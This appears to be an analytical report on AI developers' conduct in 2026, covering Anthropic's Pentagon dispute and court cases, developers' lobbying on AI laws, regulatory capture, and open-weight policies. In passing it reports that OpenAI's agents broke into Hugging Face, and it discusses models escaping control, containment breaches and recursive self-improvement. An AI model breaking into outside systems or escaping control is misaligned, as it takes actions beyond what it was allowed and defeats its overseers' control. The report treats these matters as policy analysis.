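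One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By September, it claimed that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These figures come from Anthropic, which was suing over the losses and so had reason to estimate them high.

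Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government-wide ban, the ban on contractors and one of the designations on 26 March, then struck them down on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

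The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore didn't have to find that Anthropic meant any harm, only that a restricted model might fail during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

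Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request. In the meantime, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider bans.

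The courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government. Lin thought it was mainly Anthropic's public criticism, in which case a developer that refused quietly might lose only the contract. The Washington majority thought it was the refusal of a contract term, in which case any developer that refused could expect the same treatment. Even after Anthropic's case, the consequences of refusing are therefore still uncertain.

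### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the wording and what OpenAI called its three red lines. Two were the same as Anthropic's, and the third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Google reached an agreement in late April. Its known terms come from news reports, including The Next Web's coverage and Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

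| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
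| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety settings | Anthropic trains the model but can't monitor or change it after delivery | OpenAI keeps control | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the government's own rules. If neither the law nor department policy requires a human to control a weapon, the published clause does not forbid OpenAI's model from controlling it. OpenAI answers that it runs the model only on cloud servers, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. It also argues that the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen them. But the published wording gives a version date only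 for the directive on autonomous weapons.

OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. On 2 March, it announced an additional clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Amodei had raised this problem four days earlier. The department may have been willing to give a friendlier company what it had denied Anthropic, or the public dispute may have made the concession easier to obtain, in which case Anthropic's refusal improved a rival's contract.

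Google seems to have conceded more than OpenAI. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company could not veto uses and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". According to Fortune (2026), xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to OpenAI's. That does not show what limits, if any, xAI obtained.

Six of the seven companies accepted the general permission, though they differed in how much control they gave up. Anthropic thought its restrictions differed enough from limits tied to the law to justify losing the contract. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the department's last offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". OpenAI believes that its combination of contract terms, technical controls and staff oversight protects the same red lines better than Anthropic's old contract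 did. Outsiders can't verify these claims without seeing the full contracts and how the department uses the models.

### How fair the comparison is

Researchers seldom see one customer make nearly the same demand of several developers within about half a year. However, these companies differed in several ways that could have affected their answers, whereas a controlled experiment would have varied only the characteristic under study.

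- **Existing contracts.** Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work, so accepting meant abandoning restrictions that the department had lived with for two years. OpenAI had stayed out of classified work because, it says, its safeguards weren't ready. It was negotiating a new contract, which made concessions less conspicuous.
- **Other revenue.** Google, Microsoft and Amazon have large businesses outside AI, which should have made it easier for them to do without a military contract. But a ban on dealing with military contractors could also have damaged those businesses. Fortune reported that Google could cite serious legal and business risks if it refused.
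- **Staff opinion.** More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to refuse, and employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. These employees were not a random sample, so their letters can't show whether staff opinion was stronger at Anthropic than elsewhere.
- **Order.** Anthropic had to answer before anyone knew whether the government would carry out its threats. Google signed two months later, having seen both the penalties and the California court's suspension of most of them.

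The order in which the companies answered matters most, because earlier answers affected later ones. Once the government had punished Anthropic, refusing looked riskier to the companies that answered later, and once OpenAI had signed, the department had less need of any particular supplier. The six acceptances are therefore weaker evidence of how developers behave than six independent decisions would be. The comparison also can't show whether Anthropic refused because of its values, its existing contract or something else.

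### What one refusal refutes

One refusal is enough to disprove the claim that no developer could refuse, however many accepted. Anthropic, a frontier developer, kept the two restrictions even though the government threatened it with severe penalties. Seven months later it was still in business, and Reuters described its planned public share sale as highly anticipated. The claim is false unless one of these facts is wrong or irrelevant.

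The claim that developers tend to accept what a powerful government customer demands still holds despite Anthropic's refusal. Six acceptances and one refusal fit it well, and developers have an obvious reason to accept, since the government offers contracts to those who agree and can harm those who don't. Anthropic's punishment may make the next developer even less likely to refuse. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can promise to keep safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation.

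A defender of the necessity claim can also narrow it. A court suspended the broadest penalties against Anthropic within a month, and Hegseth chose not to use the Defense Production Act. Perhaps no developer could refuse a government that faced no such court, or that forced the developer to comply. This much narrower claim is reasonable, and Anthropic's case doesn't refute it, but it can't excuse developers that accepted the Pentagon's terms in the United States in 2026.

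The penalties that the courts left in place are some evidence of how much a developer can withstand. Lin wrote that the government's actions threatened to cripple Anthropic. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the remaining designation, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. These assessments could both be right, because Lin was considering bans covering every federal agency and all military contractors, whereas the appeals court was considering a narrower exclusion. Anthropic has shown that a developer can survive the narrower exclusion for some months, but no developer has yet faced the full penalties for long.

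### Was refusing profitable?

Some critics reply that Anthropic gave up nothing, because its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the refusal. Even if they are right, their reply supports only the claim that developers do whatever pays best. It doesn't show that developers must accept such terms to survive, because a developer that can profit by refusing could survive either choice.

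Downloads are poor evidence for that claim. They are free, and an app's chart position shows only how it did relative to other apps that day. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. At an illustrative price of $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed about 420,000 additional subscribers, each staying for two years, to replace it. Replacing $2 billion in a single year, towards the low end of the loss Anthropic said it feared, would have taken more than eight million. Neither figure includes the cost of serving the subscribers, so the true numbers would be higher. The calculation also omits some gains, such as attracting recruits who admired the decision or keeping employees who would have left if Anthropic had accepted.

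The best evidence for the profit explanation would be a forecast from before 26 February in which Anthropic's executives predicted that public sympathy would be worth more than the business they would lose. Plans for an advertising campaign about the refusal would also support this explanation. The best evidence against it would be forecasts of a large net loss that executives accepted anyway. According to the public record, Anthropic had heard the threats before it refused, and the government had never given an American company this designation. It is therefore plausible that executives expected a large loss, though they might have doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threats or that courts would let him.

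The Information later published what it described as an internal memo that Amodei wrote on the day of the penalties. He said Anthropic had "held our red lines with integrity" and dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". The memo is limited evidence of his motives, though a private message can be more revealing than a press release. He wrote it after the decision, when his staff had just learned that the president had banned their product, so he had reason to sound principled.

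The profit explanation also has to account for the companies that accepted the terms. If refusing was profitable because consumers admired it, OpenAI should have found refusing attractive too, since ChatGPT has a huge public audience. A defender could answer that only the first company to refuse gets the credit, or that Anthropic's customers care unusually much about safety. Either answer makes the explanation easier to test, because it predicts who will refuse next time. The philosopher Karl Popper held that an assumption added to save a theory is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable. Saying that each company must have found its own choice more profitable, whatever it chose, does not meet that standard.

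If Anthropic did expect a loss, its refusal is some evidence of an organisational value, but the company would also have to act on that value consistently. Amodei claims that it had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is Anthropic's own account, and the decision also suited its campaign for stricter controls on selling chips to China. A better test would be whether Anthropic keeps the two restrictions if the department offers to lift the designation in return for dropping them.

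### Do companies that refuse eventually lose?

Others accept that Anthropic survived the first months but say a company that refuses will lose in the end. The September ruling gives them some support. Contractors who want military work now have reason to build their products on a rival's model, and changing back later would be expensive. Rivals can also use the revenue and experience from military work to improve their models.

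This argument is reasonable only if its supporters say what losing means and when they expect it to happen. They might predict, for example, that by the end of 2028 Anthropic will have closed, fallen well behind the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms, or agreed to all lawful uses. Without a date, Anthropic's survival could never count as evidence against the argument, however long it lasted. Supporters also need to compare Anthropic with the companies that accepted, since some of those will fail too.

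Suppose, for illustration, that a company faces a 30% chance of ruin each year if it refuses and a 5% chance if it accepts. Its chance of surviving nine months would be 77% if it refused and 96% if it accepted, so Anthropic's survival until November is weak evidence about which risk it faces. Over five years, the chances would fall to 17% and 77%, and survival would be much stronger evidence. Even if the annual risk were 30%, a company could still refuse, though doing so would be dangerous.

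In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Fourteen months later, it agreed to the classified deal, despite its employees' letter, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

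Google's removal of its pledge supports the view that companies' refusals don't last. But Google remained one of the world's most profitable companies throughout, so it did not drop the pledge to avoid ruin. The contract it gave up in 2018 was also small, and no official threatened to ban its products across the government, so refusing was much easier for Google than for Anthropic. When Google removed the pledge, its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Competition for military contracts probably mattered as well, though the public explanation can't show how much.

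Google still refused some military work after it removed the pledge. A year later, in February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

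## What developers ask of lawmakers

People make two opposing claims about what AI developers want from lawmakers. Some say that AI companies praise regulation in public and fight it in private. Others say that large AI companies want regulation because it burdens smaller rivals more. Both claims can be true of the same company only if they concern different rules, so testing either one means looking at particular laws.

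### Who supported which laws

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later and mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report, according to lockestep1776's *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to meet their binding duties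 under the EU's AI Act.

Developers also take positions on pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* named Meta among the most aggressive supporters of the ban. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported Amodei's criticism. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

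| Law or proposal | Developers in favour | Developers against, or asking for changes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after lawmakers amended it | OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Meta | Anthropic |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |
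| SB 53, California (2025) | Anthropic, before it passed; Meta, afterwards | OpenAI wanted companies that followed European or federal rules to count as complying |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, once the governor had signed it | Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had called an earlier version too broad |
| Massachusetts AI safety bill (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI, which suggested a requirement like one in an Illinois bill |
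| Federal law overriding state rules (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic, unless the federal law is strict |

Neither claim is true of every developer. Meta, one of the largest, rejected the EU code and openly backed the ban on state laws. It neither praised those rules in public nor wanted to use them against smaller rivals. xAI also publicly opposed Colorado's AI law, suing to block it in April 2026.

Developers seem readiest to support a law that requires roughly what they already do, and this tendency fits the table better. Most developers that took a position opposed SB 1047, which would have exposed them to audits and lawsuits, but they mostly accepted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require them to publish and report. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had policies similar to its own. Anthropic fairly often goes further than the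 others. In Massachusetts, for example, it supported a bill that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### Public support and private lobbying

Showing that a company privately opposes a rule it publicly supports requires a public statement and a less public act that concern the same rule. In June 2023, TIME magazine reported a case that comes close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was touring the world calling for AI regulation, while his company had sent EU officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. OpenAI could fairly answer that a company can want regulation without accepting every draft. The charge is stronger when a company lobbies for less than it has publicly said a law should contain.

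Political donations raise a different problem because it can be unclear whether the company or an individual is acting. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it in December 2025. By then Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a major backer of Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million in commitments. The group had made Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the act, its first target. Brockman gave his own money, so the donations were not strictly OpenAI's doing. Nor were they secret, since election law requires the group to disclose its donors. They are still relevant to predicting OpenAI's conduct.

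Anthropic spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Supporters of regulation took the withdrawal as a sign that opposing regulation had become unpopular, though Meta may have thought its money was achieving little. Developers and their executives were funding both sides of the same election, so the claim that AI companies spend money to stop regulation is at best true of some of them.

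Lobbying figures are harder to interpret. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the total doesn't show whether the lobbyists were asking for stronger rules, weaker rules or something else. In California, for instance, Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data centres. The text that lobbyists bring to a meeting is much better evidence, and one of Anthropic's texts leaked in October 2026.

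### The draft bill that leaked

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft federal bill on frontier AI. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relayed the main terms. Developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would periodically examine the developers, who could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings.

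The government could halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, but could not suspend it itself. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

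In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who read the full text and found further hurdles. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not have to defer to that explanation and would also have to consider the harm to the developer. States would lose the power to suspend models to protect their residents. Calvin concluded that the bill would protect people less against catastrophe than existing law does.

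The draft would also have overridden state rules on third-party audits, public disclosure of risks and incident reports. The last two make up most of SB 53 apart from whistleblower protection, which the draft would have left to the states. In June, Anthropic had published a framework for federal legislation, and in its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it wrote that pre-emption should be "surgical". Bores pointed out that the framework also asked Congress not to pre-empt state law unless the federal regime matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. He argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and weaker than some state laws on matters such as internal use and reporting times, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have pre-empted state law at all.

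Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had proposed. He thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, mainly because the draft gave officials little power to write new rules or order an emergency shutdown. But he added that those are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the administration had already punished it over military use and, in June, had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A narrow shutdown power therefore protects Anthropic from both lost revenue and retaliation, and the text alone doesn't show which mattered more to the company.

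Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices that had asked what it might look like. It didn't include everything the company wanted. He said that the $1 billion and 50-person figures came straight from California law, though it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He also defended the court's role as a guard against abuse and mentioned two additions since June. The draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and it would require developers to report any model that broke containment and reached outside systems.

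The reply about California law is accurate but incomplete. California uses those figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and disclose. A high threshold in such a law limits paperwork, but in the draft it would limit when a court could stop a model, so copying it had much larger consequences. thezvi objects that the figures would have triggered nothing in the July attack, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That seems right about halting a model, but by Cimino's account OpenAI would have had to report the attack.

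Cimino also promised to revise the draft's language on pre-emption to "better match the intentions" of the June framework, in effect conceding that the private draft had gone further than the public framework. This is evidence that developers ask for less regulation in private than in public, and it concerns Anthropic, the company with the strongest public record of supporting regulation. It does not show that Anthropic was fighting regulation as such, because the draft would have created binding federal duties when Congress had passed no AI safety law.

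### The principles Amodei published in November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for AI legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he intends them to apply to companies at or near the frontier. The principles are considerably stricter than the draft.

| | The October draft, as reported | Amodei's essay of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
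| Risk assessment | Safety frameworks, public reports on new models and incident reports | Assessments before training or internal use as well as before release |
| Testing and auditing | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Government agencies, or bodies they license, do the testing |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators have a continuing role | Evaluators have access like an employee's at every frontier developer |
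| Limit on self-improvement | None | A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation |
| Pacing the frontier | A court can halt a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk | Officials can block any model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards |
| State law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States remain free to go further in most areas |

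The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. He wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for state law, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

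Cimino said in October that ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic hadn't worked out how to put them into law, which could explain why the waiting period and the capability thresholds were missing. That explains the change on state law less well, because Anthropic had held a view on pre-emption for years. The company may also have been influenced by criticism of the draft, or by the midterm elections on 3 November, after which Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift. If a stricter law is coming anyway, a company loses little by asking for one and may gain influence over the details.

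An executive can use an essay to describe the law he would like, but a lobbyist's draft shows what his company would settle for. Anthropic could therefore sincerely hold the November principles and still accept a bill like the October one. The next draft its lobbyists circulate will be better evidence of how much difference the essay made, especially if it includes the waiting period and leaves SB 53 in place.

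### OpenAI's national rules and the White House accord

OpenAI has also asked for mandatory rules, as long as they are national. It released its own federal proposal in June, eight days before Anthropic published its framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for specifying pre-emption in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors on which everything else depends. If Congress enacted such a plan without settling those details, states would lose their powers before the federal system meant to replace them had been built. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was again pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

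Critics can treat OpenAI's federal proposals as a way to get rid of state laws, while defenders can answer that a single national rule makes more sense than fifty because a model is trained once and used everywhere. lockestep1776 makes the defenders' case well, arguing that states should regulate how people use AI within their borders but that only Congress should regulate how developers build it. A national rule could still be strict, so if OpenAI wants uniformity, it should accept a federal law at least as strict as the strictest state's. Its letters to Massachusetts are weak evidence of its motive, because it could have objected to that bill for differing from other states' laws or for being too demanding.

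On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it for encouraging steps like Anthropic's own embedded evaluators. But signing doesn't show whether a company wants binding rules, since it might sign as a first step towards them or to make lawmakers feel less need to act. Meta and Anthropic both signed, although they had taken opposite sides on the 2025 ban on state laws.

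### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry controls its regulator or the rules that regulator applies. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was damaging start-ups.

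The charge is plausible because much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A law that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but 10% from one earning $100 million. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar argument about Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thinks that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

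The laws Anthropic has supported exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* explains that Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer only if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that today's frontier models use about a hundred times that much computation. The objection would be strong if computation were the only condition, but a start-up that trained such a model would still be exempt unless it also met the revenue or spending condition.

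If the rules hurt any rival, it is more likely to be a medium-sized one. In the example above, a developer earning $600 million would pay 1.7% of its revenue, more than eighty times the share the largest company pays, while a developer earning $400 million would pay nothing. Exempt companies could still bear some indirect costs, for instance if large customers expected them to meet the same standards. Sacks' charge would be more convincing if he named the companies the rules would hurt. Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google, and neither would struggle to pay for compliance.

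Hot Air makes a different argument about capture, which exemptions don't address. It says the people qualified to evaluate frontier models mostly come from an AI safety movement with close ties to Anthropic, so a law requiring evaluators would place Anthropic's allies inside its competitors. The article relies heavily on insinuations about people's private lives, but the shortage of independent experts is a fair concern. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, was invited in by Anthropic and still produced an awkward finding for a company calling for a slower pace. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

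Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks that sincere belief and commercial interest can coincide. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competitors. Yandle's example involved two groups, but von Thun argues that one company can have both motives, so proving that it would profit from a rule does not prove that it is insincere.

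### Positions that would reveal a motive

A position or action that serves both safety and profit is no evidence for either motive. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may serve both, as may much else that developers ask for. For example, Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. Such controls would slow Chinese developers, who he fears would be reckless and who also compete with Anthropic.

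The informative positions are those that would hurt a company more than its rivals. The proposed waiting period might be one. Suppose a developer must wait 60 days before its new model can help with research, using the old model in the meantime. The developer loses 30 days' worth of work if the new model would have made its research 50% faster, but only six if it would have made it 10% faster. METR thought perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI doing AI research. If its rivals rely less on their own models, Anthropic was asking for a rule that would hurt it most.

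Amodei's critics assume the opposite. One post that both Hot Air and Freedom Bunker reprinted said he wanted to force competitors to wait for Anthropic to catch up. Google has also reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, so it might lose as much as Anthropic or more. Outsiders would need comparable measurements from each developer to settle this, and so far METR's detailed figures cover only Anthropic. A researcher could also watch whether a company's support for the waiting period changes if the lead changes hands. Support only while the company is behind probably reflects commercial interest. If the company still supported the wait when it was clearly ahead, it would be risking its own lead, which would be evidence of concern about safety.

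Other positions could separate the motives too:

- **Choosing evaluators.** A developer that wants lenient audits should prefer to pick its own evaluators. Letting a regulator license and assign them gives up that advantage. Bullock criticised the October draft for requiring no licences, and the November essay calls for them, though it leaves open who would choose among the licensed bodies.
- **Exemptions.** A developer that wants to burden smaller rivals should resist exemptions for them, at least in private. Anthropic praised SB 53's exemptions publicly, and when Clark criticised an early version of the RAISE Act, he worried about its effect on smaller companies. He could have been using small companies as cover for Anthropic's own objections, but this was not how someone hoping to crush them would be expected to lobby.
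- **Powers over the supporter itself.** Sincere concern about catastrophe should make a developer more willing to let officials stop its own models. Anthropic's draft permitted this but surrounded it with obstacles. Given how the administration had treated the company, the obstacles are weaker evidence of a commercial motive than they would be from a developer on good terms with the White House.

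A company can safely endorse a rule that would ruin it if everyone knows Congress will reject the rule, so its endorsement is convincing only if the rule has some chance of becoming law. Lobbying for the rule in the final weeks of a negotiation, when it might pass, is much more convincing than praising it in an essay.

### After a rule takes effect

Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that, without it, developers of increasingly powerful models might have growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. If so, the law's main effect would be to prevent a decline, which researchers couldn't observe directly. The best available evidence would come from practices the law doesn't cover. If developers kept publishing their safety frameworks but weakened other voluntary commitments over the same period, it would be reasonable to think the law was keeping them from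 cutting back on disclosure.

Developers' practices have converged most visibly on publishing safety frameworks, and the burst of publishing before the legal deadlines suggests that the law was a cause. But three sources of pressure overlapped: the Seoul promise of 2024, the EU's duties, which began in August 2025, and SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. When xAI published its full framework in August 2025, both the Seoul promise and the EU's rules gave it reason to do so, and SB 53 had not yet passed. Meta published its framework in February 2025, before any of the legal duties applied.

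The law more clearly shaped Anthropic's compliance framework, which the company wrote specifically for SB 53 and kept separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi sees this as a sign that developers will write one version for the law and another "for real". A more innocent reason to separate the documents is that SB 53 lets California fine a developer that fails to follow its own published framework, which makes ambitious promises in it riskier. Either way, a law that enforces promises gives developers a reason to promise less in the documents it covers.

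SB 53's effects are hard to isolate. If developers just above its $500 million revenue line changed their practices after January 2026 and those just below it did not, general concern about safety would be an unlikely explanation. But very few frontier developers are near the line, and most of those above it also sell in Europe, where similar duties apply.

Details that appear in only one law offer a better test. From January 2027, a developer that operates in both California and New York will have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. lockestep1776 predicts that companies will follow the shorter deadline everywhere. If reports to California, which previously took a week or two, start arriving within three days, New York's law will be the most likely cause.

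## Which developers publish their model weights

The disputes over military contracts and state laws mostly involved American companies, so they are weak evidence about developers elsewhere. A longer list of developers allows a fairer test of another common claim, that AI developers keep their best models closed. Customers can use a closed model through the developer's website or a paid connection, but they can't download its weights. With the weights, they could run the model themselves and keep using it if the developer raised its prices or shut down.

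The table covers six American organisations, five Chinese companies and Mistral, which is French. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard licences that let anyone use, change and sell what they download.

| Developer | Weights it has published | Licence | Is its strongest model open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No Claude model | None | No |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, in August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Google | The Gemma models | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 | No |
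| Meta | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open | Apache 2.0 for Glimmer; Meta's own for Spark Open | No |
| xAI | Older models, such as Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 | Apache 2.0 for Grok-1; xAI's own for Grok 2.5 | No |
| Alibaba | Many Qwen models | Mostly Apache 2.0 | No; it sells its Max models only as a service |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 and many smaller models | Apache 2.0 for Large 3 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Its main models | MIT | Yes |
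| Moonshot | The Kimi models | MIT for Kimi K2, but very large businesses must credit it | Yes |
| Z.ai | The GLM models | MIT for GLM-5 | Yes |
| Xiaomi | The MiMo models | MIT for MiMo-V2-Flash | Yes |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit | The Olmo models, with their training data and code | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

Six of the twelve developers publish their strongest model, so it is false that all of them, or even most of them, keep their best models closed. If Xiaomi and Ai2 are left out, six of the remaining ten keep theirs closed, which is a majority. The five American companies are the only group in which every member keeps its best model closed. Nationality doesn't fully explain the difference, since Alibaba is Chinese and keeps its best model closed, while Ai2 is American and publishes its best model.

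Models described as "open" also come with very different license terms. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek lets cloud companies resell its models freely. Running Muse Spark Open at home takes two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, so most people will have to rent it from a cloud company. Meta's restriction matters because many of those companies earn more than $20 million a year.

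### Why a leader charges and a follower gives its model away

A developer can charge for a model only if customers can't get something as good for nothing. Suppose a million customers would each pay $2 a month for every month by which a closed model is ahead of the best free one. With a lead of *L* months, the developer earns 24*L* million dollars a year. Suppose that publishing the weights would instead be worth $30 million a year, because it attracts users for the developer's other products, recruits, and outside programmers who find faults and build tools. Ignoring the cost of running the model, staying closed pays better when

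24*L* > 30, or *L* > 1.25 months.

These figures are invented, but the real lead is probably also measured in months. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate, published in September 2026, that the best open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. With a four-month lead, the developer in the example would earn $96 million by staying closed. A developer whose model is no better than the free ones would earn nothing by staying closed and should publish. If this account is right, a developer's policy will change when its lead over the best free model crosses the threshold, even if nobody at the company changes their mind about openness.

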